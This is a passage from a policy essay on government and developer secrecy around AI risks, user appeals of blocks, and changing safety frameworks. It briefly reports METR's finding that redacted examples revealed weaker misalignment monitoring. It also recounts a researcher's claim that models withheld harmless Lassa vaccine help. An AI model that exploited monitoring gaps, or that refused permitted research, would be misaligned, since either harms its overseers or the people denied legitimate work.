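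The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners.

The order thus made the category public but classified the evidence and the criterion. It did not classify the framework, so many observers expected to see it when officials finished it at the start of August. But a White House official said the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In September, a second *Scoop* in Axios (2026) reported that officials had shown companies the final text at a meeting in early August but hadn't let them scan or photograph it, so the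 companies had since been working largely from memory.

People briefed on the text told reporters that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August adds that the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Open models are exempt, though Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering whether to include them.

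A month later, even companies that had seen the text were unsure what it covered. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". If that is accurate, the published order and the secret framework leave a developer about equally unsure what is covered. Companies that weren't invited are worse off. Fortune (2026) reported that the covered models, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and much of the industry.

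More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). One nonprofit, Protect Democracy, used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies, to request the text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It sued on 1 September to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's main complaint, that the executive branch controls the release of AI models without oversight from Congress or the public.

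The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) thought these revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In September the two sides reached an agreement about further records, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

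Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October officials sent Protect Democracy an index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which officials withheld partly on national security grounds and partly to protect internal deliberations. Another is a draft executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a model.

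The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which suggested that the framework was unclassified. They could both be true if the final text repeats details of the classified threshold, but then officials could have blacked out those details and released the rest. Officials maintained that no part of the records could be separated for release. As of early November, there was no sign that a court had ruled on the claim.

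For the messages about partners, officials cited commercial confidentiality as well as security, because the names come from the companies' customer lists. Keeping the names secret is also reasonable on security grounds, since a thief who wanted access to a powerful model would like to know which hospital or water company has it. But that argument doesn't cover the criteria for choosing partners, which the government hasn't published either.

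Critics of the framework mostly accept that some of it should be secret. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, concedes that developers would quickly game a benchmark if its prompts, attack methods and scoring rules were public. She objects to letting confidentiality "swallow the standard", the designation and any real means of challenging it. She thinks the standard matters even though participation is voluntary, because federal agencies can prefer suppliers whose models have been through the process, and that preference can become a requirement. She proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish a common method and that the NSA keep the details of threats in a confidential annex. But officials had already told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models, within about a week of the order, according to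 a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a similar division between what is published and what is kept secret. She would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the steps the NSA director follows to reach a decision, so that a developer could predict before training ends whether its model will be covered. She cites the precedent of export control, where officials published the key lengths at which encryption needed a licence but kept their assessment methods classified.

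One weakness of the comparison is that hacking ability, unlike key length, isn't a number. A published figure for computing power would be clear but a poor measure of danger, as De Mooy acknowledges, and she would use it only as a first screen. A description in words would be vaguer. It might also reveal a little about what the NSA thinks American defences can withstand, which is probably the best reason for classifying the threshold. But OpenAI and Google already publish cyber thresholds in words, and the government has not explained why it would be more dangerous for officials to publish one in similar detail.

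### The nuclear classifier

Secrecy is easier to defend for nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is Restricted Data, which most of an AI company's staff may not lawfully see. The company therefore can't write a complete list of it, and only the state can hold one. OpenAI responded by leaving nuclear capabilities off the list of risks it formally tracks, while Anthropic asked the government for help.

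Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. It described the work in August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. NNSA specialists spent about a year probing Claude models for nuclear risks, then drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's engineers to use it, and the engineers built a classifier from it.

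Anthropic didn't want to give its users' conversations to a weapons agency, so it generated a few hundred artificial prompts to test the classifier and compared the classifier's labels with the NNSA's. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96%. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

These are good results for a first test, but even 300 harmless prompts without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1%. That rate would still produce many false alarms in ordinary use, where nearly all conversations are harmless. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some real conversations in which people were only discussing the news. Anthropic relied on a further review of groups of conversations to recognise the mistake.

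The state keeps the weapons data, the company gets a less sensitive criterion derived from it, and the public gets the category and an accuracy figure of 96%. It is an achievement that a company can enforce a list it may not read. But the accuracy figure measures agreement with the NNSA's labels, and outsiders cannot check whether those labels are sensible. A reactor physicist whose questions keep triggering the classifier cannot tell whether the indicators are too broad or the classifier is making errors. Anthropic and the NNSA could reduce this problem without revealing any indicator by publishing examples of legitimate questions that should always pass.

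### Flaws that AI finds

Governments had already classified nuclear secrets when AI companies began to worry about them. In 2026, AI models started to produce hazardous knowledge that no government had classified, and their developers had to decide what to do with it.

The clearest cases come from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Anthropic published the early findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which describes a serious attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

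On 30 November Anthropic released four more papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main new standards for resisting quantum computers. One contained a new attack. An outside panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack didn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Because the papers were public and computers could check the proofs, other cryptographers could test the panel's conclusion.

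Two days later the US government announced that American companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported them to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods.

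In all these cases the developers published attacks that threatened no system in use and withheld the ones that did. That rule is sensible because a software company can often repair a faulty program within days, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every system that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years switching their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Anyone who learned of a withheld attack before then could use it against systems that still rely on the old methods.

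Here there is a case for keeping secret even roughly what kind of information is being withheld. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms. Knowing that a mathematical problem has a solution makes the solution much easier to find, so naming the broken algorithm would show every well-equipped laboratory where to direct its computing power. The public can still act on the warning without the name, because everyone is advised to move to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. A bank can do this without knowing which of its older methods is weak, though it can't tell which systems to replace first.

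This partial disclosure caused problems within days. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone issued a notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin uses a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and holders couldn't tell from the joint statement whether that mathematics is affected. Conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The two official descriptions may be compatible, since a threat can be significant without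 being immediate, but outsiders have no evidence to judge by.

Secrecy of this kind should also have an end date. The two companies found the flaws independently, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If two teams could do it within a few months, a third probably can. Hiding the method gives systems time to switch, and once most have switched, the main reason for hiding it is gone. A weaker reason remains, because someone may have kept copies of old encrypted messages. Neither company has given a date for publication.

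The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had gone further and asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any remaining work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. A pause would differ from withholding a result because it would stop people, including those who could fix a weakness, from learning about it at all. The companies defended their testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

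The NSA has tried to manage civilian cryptography before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish ciphers strong enough to worry the agency, and its director, Bobby Inman, looked for a way to see their papers in advance. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, which recommended a voluntary system in 1981. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with only two members appointed by the NSA, and could still publish against the committee's advice. George Davida, a computer scientist in the study group, dissented and argued against any restraint on non-governmental research.

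Like that system, the 2026 consultations are voluntary, at least formally. But the 1981 proposal was public, so researchers could read it before deciding whether to take part, and it gave people other than the author and the agency a role in disputes. Nobody has published comparable terms for the consultations between the government and the two companies. The stakes are also higher, because the companies know of weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, whereas a manuscript in 1981 usually described a new cipher or a theoretical result. That strengthens the case for withholding the method, but it doesn't justify hiding who decides on disclosure or when they will reconsider.

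### What developers leave out

Developers also withhold parts of their own risk assessments. Anthropic may redact the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, and it can add other reasons. Of the four stated reasons, only public safety rests directly on the argument about attackers, though legal duties such as export control may reflect it. Protecting intellectual property is legitimate, but it is meant to protect the company from competitors and not to keep the public safe from weapons.

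The rules contain some useful checks. Anthropic must show readers where it has redacted something and aims to give a short reason. It shares the full report with at least 200 employees, any of whom can object that the public version leaves out too much. When it commissions a full outside review, the reviewer must also assess the redactions, including whether they affect any disagreement the reviewer has with the company. These checks apply to the Risk Reports and don't oblige Anthropic to publish the constitution of its biology classifier, which is closer to what a user needs to know.

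In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Some of the examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe as low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one.

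A reader who had only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But METR could report whether the examples reflected well or badly on the monitoring without describing them. Outside reviewers can do the same for other hidden evidence if the people who hold it let them see it and publish their conclusions.

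## How a restriction can be challenged

METR could dispute Anthropic's risk assessment because Anthropic let it see the redacted examples. A user whose question a classifier has just blocked is in a weaker position. Whether they can contest the block depends on four elements:

- notice: they learn that someone has restricted them, and under which rule
- reasons: they get an explanation specific enough to answer
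- a different reviewer: someone other than the first decider looks at the case again
- a remedy: the reviewer can change the result soon enough for the change to matter.

These are ordinary requirements of administrative law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that before officials stopped a person's welfare payments, they had to provide notice with reasons, a chance to respond, and a decision-maker who had taken no part in the original decision. Like the First Amendment, this rule binds governments, not AI developers. The other requirements are of little use without notice. Users could hardly dispute Fable 5's hidden limit on language-model development until they knew it existed.

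Challenging a rule is different from seeking an exemption under it. A hospital toxicologist might argue that a classifier restricts toxicology too broadly, and if the developer agrees, everyone with similar questions benefits. Or the toxicologist might ask for access as a verified clinician, which leaves the rule unchanged for everyone else. Exemptions are usually quicker and don't require the rule-maker to admit a mistake. They may also make the rule harder to change, because the people best able to argue against it no longer have a reason to.

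### Licences, appeals and courts

An export licence is an exemption of this kind, and the procedure for getting one is fairly well developed. An exporter who doubts that an item is on the control list can first ask BIS to classify it, and the bureau has 14 days to answer under the regulations. An exporter with a more general question about how the rules apply can request an advisory opinion. BIS issued its three opinions on cloud computing in response to such requests.

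If BIS plans to refuse a licence, it must first tell the applicant the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations behind the refusal. It must also describe any changes that would make the application acceptable. The applicant has 20 days to reply and, after a final refusal, 45 days to appeal to the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security, whose decision is final within the department.

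The Under Secretary runs BIS, so the reviewer is a different person but hardly independent. The procedure also covers only decisions, not regulations, so an exporter who thinks an entry on the list is misguided can ask the department to amend it but can't appeal against it. Howard Lutnick signed the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and an appeal against it would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary, who works for him.

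Courts have less power over export controls than over most government decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people ask a judge to strike down an agency's action because it is arbitrary or poorly supported, but the Export Control Reform Act excludes that kind of review for nearly everything the Commerce Department does under it. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the statute.

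The second argument is hard to win. In 2020 the department restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. Changji Esquel sued, arguing that Congress had not authorised such a restriction on human rights grounds. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the restriction. The court's standard requires a challenger to show that the department violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute, so the department can win even if its reading of the law is doubtful. This standard matters for the June letter because many of the lawyers who criticised the letter called its legal basis novel or uncertain rather than plainly unlawful.

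### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up and Anthropic customer, sued the government over the letter on 23 June, eleven days after Anthropic switched the models off. It filed the suit in a federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had been building Fable 5 into its products for drafting and managing legal cases, and it employs developers who work remotely from Canada.

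MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The act leaves open few kinds of challenge, and a claim that an order exceeds the statute is one of them. Specifically, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to an AI model hosted in the cloud. It also stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" against it, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. This was probably because a plaintiff must show that the defendant caused its loss, and it was Anthropic that had cut off the service.

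The company asked the judge to cancel the order. It also asked for its access back while the case went on, to keep its business from being destroyed, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026). A favourable judgment two years later would be worth very little to a start-up that depends on one model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. Nothing suggests that the lawsuit was the reason, since Anthropic had already negotiated a partial exemption. Legion got back what it most needed, but no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. The government could now argue that the case is moot, as it did in the hydrogen bomb case. Legion's best reply would be that courts sometimes still decide a case if the government stopped voluntarily and could do the same thing again. Without that exception,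 an order this short would nearly always end before a judge could rule on it.

### The bird flu papers

Longer disputes have sometimes changed the result. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

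The US government asked its advisory board on biosecurity, the NSABB, to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, but the government passed the advice on and the journals held the papers back.

Fouchier and Kawaoka objected, as did many other flu researchers. They argued that scientists in countries where H5N1 was circulating needed to know which mutations to look for. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people in Geneva, most of them flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the NSABB met again, heard from both men, and read revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12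 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

The reversal came partly from better information. Fouchier's revised manuscript made clear that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, which early reports had left in doubt. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the withheld details only to people who needed them, so the compromise the board had proposed in December was no longer available.

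The weak point was that the NSABB was reviewing its own advice. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce its outcome, with too few speakers who might have argued the other side. The reversal may still have been right, but it would have been more convincing from a body that hadn't made the first recommendation.

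Meanwhile the Dutch government told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export under European Union rules and required a licence. Fouchier threatened to publish without one, then applied in late April 2012 and received it within days. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the rule itself. A Dutch court ruled against the center in 2013, holding that the exemption for basic scientific research didn't apply. The challenge ended in 2015, after about three years, when an appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds without deciding whether the licence had been necessary.

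American life-science policy has since dealt more with review than with appeals. The 2014 rules required institutions to set up an internal appeal for scientists who disagreed with a finding that their work was dual-use research of concern. Under the 2026 policy, the independent review body can give a second opinion on some projects before an agency decides. But nobody is entitled to a federal grant, so a scientist who disagrees with the result will often do better to redesign the experiment than to dispute its classification.

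### The control on intrusion software

The second dispute was over the wording of an export control. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for making, delivering or operating "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. Human rights groups had campaigned for limits on companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. But the text also covered technology for developing intrusion software. Security researchers objected to this part because showing a manufacturer that its product has a serious flaw often means explaining how to exploit it.

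In May 2015 BIS proposed a rule to put the control into US law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The public had 60 days to respond and submitted more than 260 comments. Most were critical, and many were from security companies, academics and independent researchers. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, some just so that its own engineers in different countries could discuss a flaw.

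BIS withheld the rule. In December 125 members of Congress wrote to the White House about the problem, and early in 2016 the Obama administration agreed to go back to Wassenaar and ask for different wording. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher and leading critic, joined the US delegation as a technical expert. The first round of talks, in 2016, achieved little because every member had to agree. In December 2017 the members adopted exemptions for technology that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack.

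Changing the text took four years, two and a half of them after the American proposal. The United States didn't bring its own version into force until March 2022. The European Union, however, had put the original wording into its own rules at the end of 2014, so companies there had to work under it during the negotiations.

This challenge succeeded partly because BIS chose to publish a draft and wait. The objectors also had unusual advantages, including the support of large companies and technical knowledge that officials lacked. Activists and journalists targeted by the spyware also had advocates in the debate, but few of them could send an engineer to the negotiations. Security researchers won a change to the rule for everyone, including people who had never commented and could not have afforded a lawyer to apply for a licence.

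### What a blocked user can do

AI developers have no equivalent of a comment period, though experts and users can influence their rules informally. A user who runs into a block has fewer options than a rejected licence applicant, and those options depend on what the company has restricted.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises a user who gets a single blocked answer to compare the request with OpenAI's usage policies and then try a narrower version. For biology, this means focusing on safety or analysis and leaving out unnecessary procedural detail. That may help a student, but a scientist planning an experiment is often asking about the procedure. Users can also press a thumbs-down button if there is one. If clearly harmless requests keep getting blocked, they can contact support with the exact message, the time, the model and a short description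 of the task, though OpenAI doesn't promise an explanation or a reply by a certain date. It says that a notice of a check doesn't in itself mean it has found a violation.

Anthropic gives users stronger rights to challenge the loss of an account than the refusal of an answer. Users with banned accounts can log in and fill out an appeal form. If the company has put an organisation on hold, a member can click a button to request a review, and someone who disagrees with a warning can write to the company. In the first two cases the company's Safeguards team reviews the decision, and Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also makes this team responsible for detecting violations. An appeal may still be a real second review if software made the original decision, but it stays within one department.

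Developers have good reason to treat single blocks differently from bans. Even an accurate classifier makes too many mistakes for anyone to write a reasoned reply to each. A ban is rarer and does more damage, since it can cut someone off from all their work. But a developer could do more than it does now without answering every complaint. It could review a random sample of disputed blocks, publish how many were mistakes, and tell each user which part of the rule their request triggered. Courts and agencies often handle large numbers of similar cases by choosing a few to decide carefully.

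Feedback may have had some effect on Anthropic's biology classifier, but the evidence is weak because the company had always planned to narrow the classifier after launch. A user who pressed the feedback button in June couldn't tell whether their complaint contributed to the improvement in August.

### Trusted access

For professional biologists, the main way around a block is trusted access, which is an exemption. Both companies have designed their biology programmes mainly for organisations.

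OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the application form and terms for its general models. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development and public health to supervised teaching. The terms refer to channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who monitors how staff use the programme. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain costs if a breach of the terms leads to claims against OpenAI.

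OpenAI runs a separate route for its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a further scheme, open to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. These institutions request an application through their account representative. Even approved institutions can't get help with weapons.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life-science research, so officials have had some part in designing the exemption. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers can apply, but the company currently provides access to vetted organisations. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos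 models for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

OpenAI is publicly more specific than Anthropic about what it expects from an applicant, but neither OpenAI's terms nor Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2 promises reasons for a refusal or describes an appeal. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. A rejected applicant at either company can presumably write to ask why, but has less to rely on than a company whose export licence BIS intends to refuse.

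### Who is hard to verify

The Nigerian government called for vaccine research after a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease endemic in West Africa. A researcher working on vaccines against the disease wanted to compare the genomes of strains circulating in Nigeria and select fragments of the virus that the immune system might recognise. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and withheld information. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped with the design, and the researcher is now ready to attach the fragments to bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and test them.

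This is one person's account, without the full exchanges, so an outsider can't judge whether ChatGPT and Claude were too cautious. Lassa virus is dangerous enough that laboratories handle it at the highest biosafety level. The researcher supports biological safeguards in principle but asks what they achieve if users can go to another model. Switching models solved the researcher's problem without a challenge to the restrictions, and gave OpenAI and Anthropic no reason to reconsider their rules.

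Another obstacle is that individuals can't apply for access, according to users in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one, and says that ChatGPT blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during an enterovirus infection. A doctoral student in the United States had already given OpenAI proof of identity but still couldn't apply. Another user worries about scientists in Brazil, who already have less access to equipment and software. The thread attracts people with complaints, so it doesn't show how common these cases are.

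Scientists in small laboratories, in poorer countries or between jobs are therefore likely to be the hardest to verify, along with students whose university hasn't signed up. Meeting the requirements depends partly on how much administration an institution can afford. A large drug company already has a compliance department and someone to watch for insider threats. A public-health laboratory in Nigeria may have neither, though it may have more reason than the drug company to study Lassa fever.

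Developers have reasons to prefer organisations to individuals. An employer can notice misuse, discipline the person responsible and pay for the damage, whereas someone could steal or fake an individual's credentials. But affiliation is weak evidence of good intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

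Individual verification also seems possible in a limited form, because Anthropic already offers it in cybersecurity. Independent researchers can apply, though Anthropic gives them only its "Defense" level of access. The doctoral student on the forum proposes a similar scheme for biology, which would start with a background check and review transcripts, grants and publications every year. The student admits that the background check would be easiest for US citizens. For someone answering a government's call for a vaccine, a letter from the national health agency might be better evidence.

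The table scores each regime on what an affected person can count on. "Partly" includes cases where the person depends on the goodwill of whoever made the rule.

| Restriction | Notice | Reasons | Different reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control: refused licence | Yes. BIS must announce that it intends to refuse | Mostly. BIS gives the legal basis but can hold back sensitive details | Partly. The head of BIS hears the appeal, and courts can review little | Yes. The applicant can still get the licence on appeal |
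| Export control: June 2026 letter | Partly. Commerce wrote to Anthropic, not to its customers | Partly. The letter cited two provisions, but officials gave the evidence only verbally | No. There was no interagency review, and no sign of a court ruling | Partly. The government lifted the order after 18 days, by its own choice |
| Life-science policy: refused funding | Yes. The definitions are public and scientists classify their own projects | Partly. The review body reports publicly, but "substantial risk" has no definition | Partly. The body reviews potential DGOF before the funding decision, not after a refusal | Partly. Scientists can redesign the project or look for private money |
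| AI developers: blocked request | Mostly. Users see a message or a notice that the model has changed | No. OpenAI and Anthropic promise no explanation of a particular block | No. Users can send feedback or, at OpenAI, contact support | Partly. Users can rephrase, and the company may improve the classifier later |
| AI developers: banned Anthropic account | Yes. The user sees the ban and an appeal form after logging in | Partly. Anthropic publishes general grounds for bans | Partly. The Safeguards team reviews appeals and also enforces the policy | Partly. The team can investigate again, but sets no deadline |
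| AI developers: refused trusted access | Unclear. OpenAI's terms don't describe how it announces a refusal | No. OpenAI's terms promise none | No. OpenAI's terms contain no appeal | No. OpenAI's terms offer none, though other models may help |

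## How the lists change over time

The international control on intrusion software took four years to change. Anthropic reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons after three months and needed no outside agreement. Speed is useful when new models come out every few weeks, but it also lets a developer relax a rule that has become inconvenient.

### Four kinds of drift

What a list covers can change in four ways. Its drafters can add a hazard, as China's ministries did when they proposed 40 more technologies in October 2026, or remove one. They can also reword an entry so that it covers more or less, sometimes widening it in some respects while narrowing it in others. The people who apply a list can also reinterpret it without changing the text, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it treated remote use of a model as an export under unchanged regulations.

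A change in how a rule is applied is harder to spot than a change in its wording, which anyone can find by comparing two versions. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. In April 2025, it replaced this rule with outside testing where the company thinks a release warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* maintains that the company had ignored the original commitment, and calls the newer text weaker "but more honest". If the company did ignore it, the rule had weakened well before its wording changed.

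Narrowing isn't always a loss, since the authors may have learned that they had exaggerated a danger. A change looks more like learning than erosion if it meets three conditions:

- The authors give a reason specific enough for someone to dispute.
- The evidence for that reason existed before the change.
- They did not make the change merely because the old rule had begun to bind, that is, to stop them from doing something they wanted to do.

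The last condition is the hardest to apply, because people often discover a rule's flaws only when it constrains them. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late, and in the same update it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than well. That reason is sensible, but a company that just found the deadline inconvenient would give the same one.

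### The developers' record

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed. The history below covers the three companies whose differing thresholds for biological weapons are most useful to compare. It comes partly from the version lists that Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep online.

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version |
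| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Tracks persuasion and all CBRN risks, among others |
| May 2024 | Google 1.0 | First version |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| February 2025 | Google 2.0 | Adds an approach to models that deceive their developers |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state CBRN programmes |
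| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops persuasion; moves nuclear and radiological risk to research |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard |
| September 2025 | Google 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops nuclear and radiological weapons; separates company plans from industry recommendations |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2 | Clarifies the AI-research threshold; gives its trust powers over outside review |
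| April 2026 | Google 3.1 | Adds lower, "tracked" levels |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Rewords the threshold for novel weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revises the AI-research threshold again |

A developer's own account of its changes can leave things out. OpenAI's 2025 framework has an appendix that describes what changed, but thezvi warns readers not to rely on it because it is incomplete.

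### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Until February 2026, Anthropic's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced them with the current two, which cover non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

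Removing nuclear weapons from the list without stating a reason fails the easiest part of the test. The removal probably had less practical effect than it appears to, since Anthropic assesses the same risks in its legally required compliance framework. But someone who read only the policy and its change log would not know why the company had listed nuclear weapons or why it later removed them.

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's February wording and the wording Anthropic has used since May differ in almost every element:

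| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | "Threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "A well-resourced team" |
| Which task | "Create/obtain and deploy" the weapon | "End-to-end agent design and deployment" |
| Size of harm | "Far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "Comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |
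| Compared with what | Not stated | Having to recruit a world-leading specialist |

The new threshold excludes some models that the old one covered and covers some that it excluded. A model that gives an expert-backed team significant help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace a leading specialist, no longer meets the threshold. One that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, now does.

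Anthropic says it changed the text to "better track the threat model of concern". This explanation is too short to dispute, and the log cites no evidence for it. The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks later. If either model was close to giving "significant help", the company had a motive to set a standard that required more than help.

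The motive was weak, however, because crossing the threshold would mainly have committed Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked anyway.

The post that accompanied version 3.0 contains a better explanation. In it, Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial was finished. Evidence like this can hardly settle whether a model "significantly" helps. Whether a model can stand in for a particular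 kind of specialist is at least a more definite question. Anthropic had this evidence before May, which supports this explanation, but it didn't connect the evidence to the rewording.

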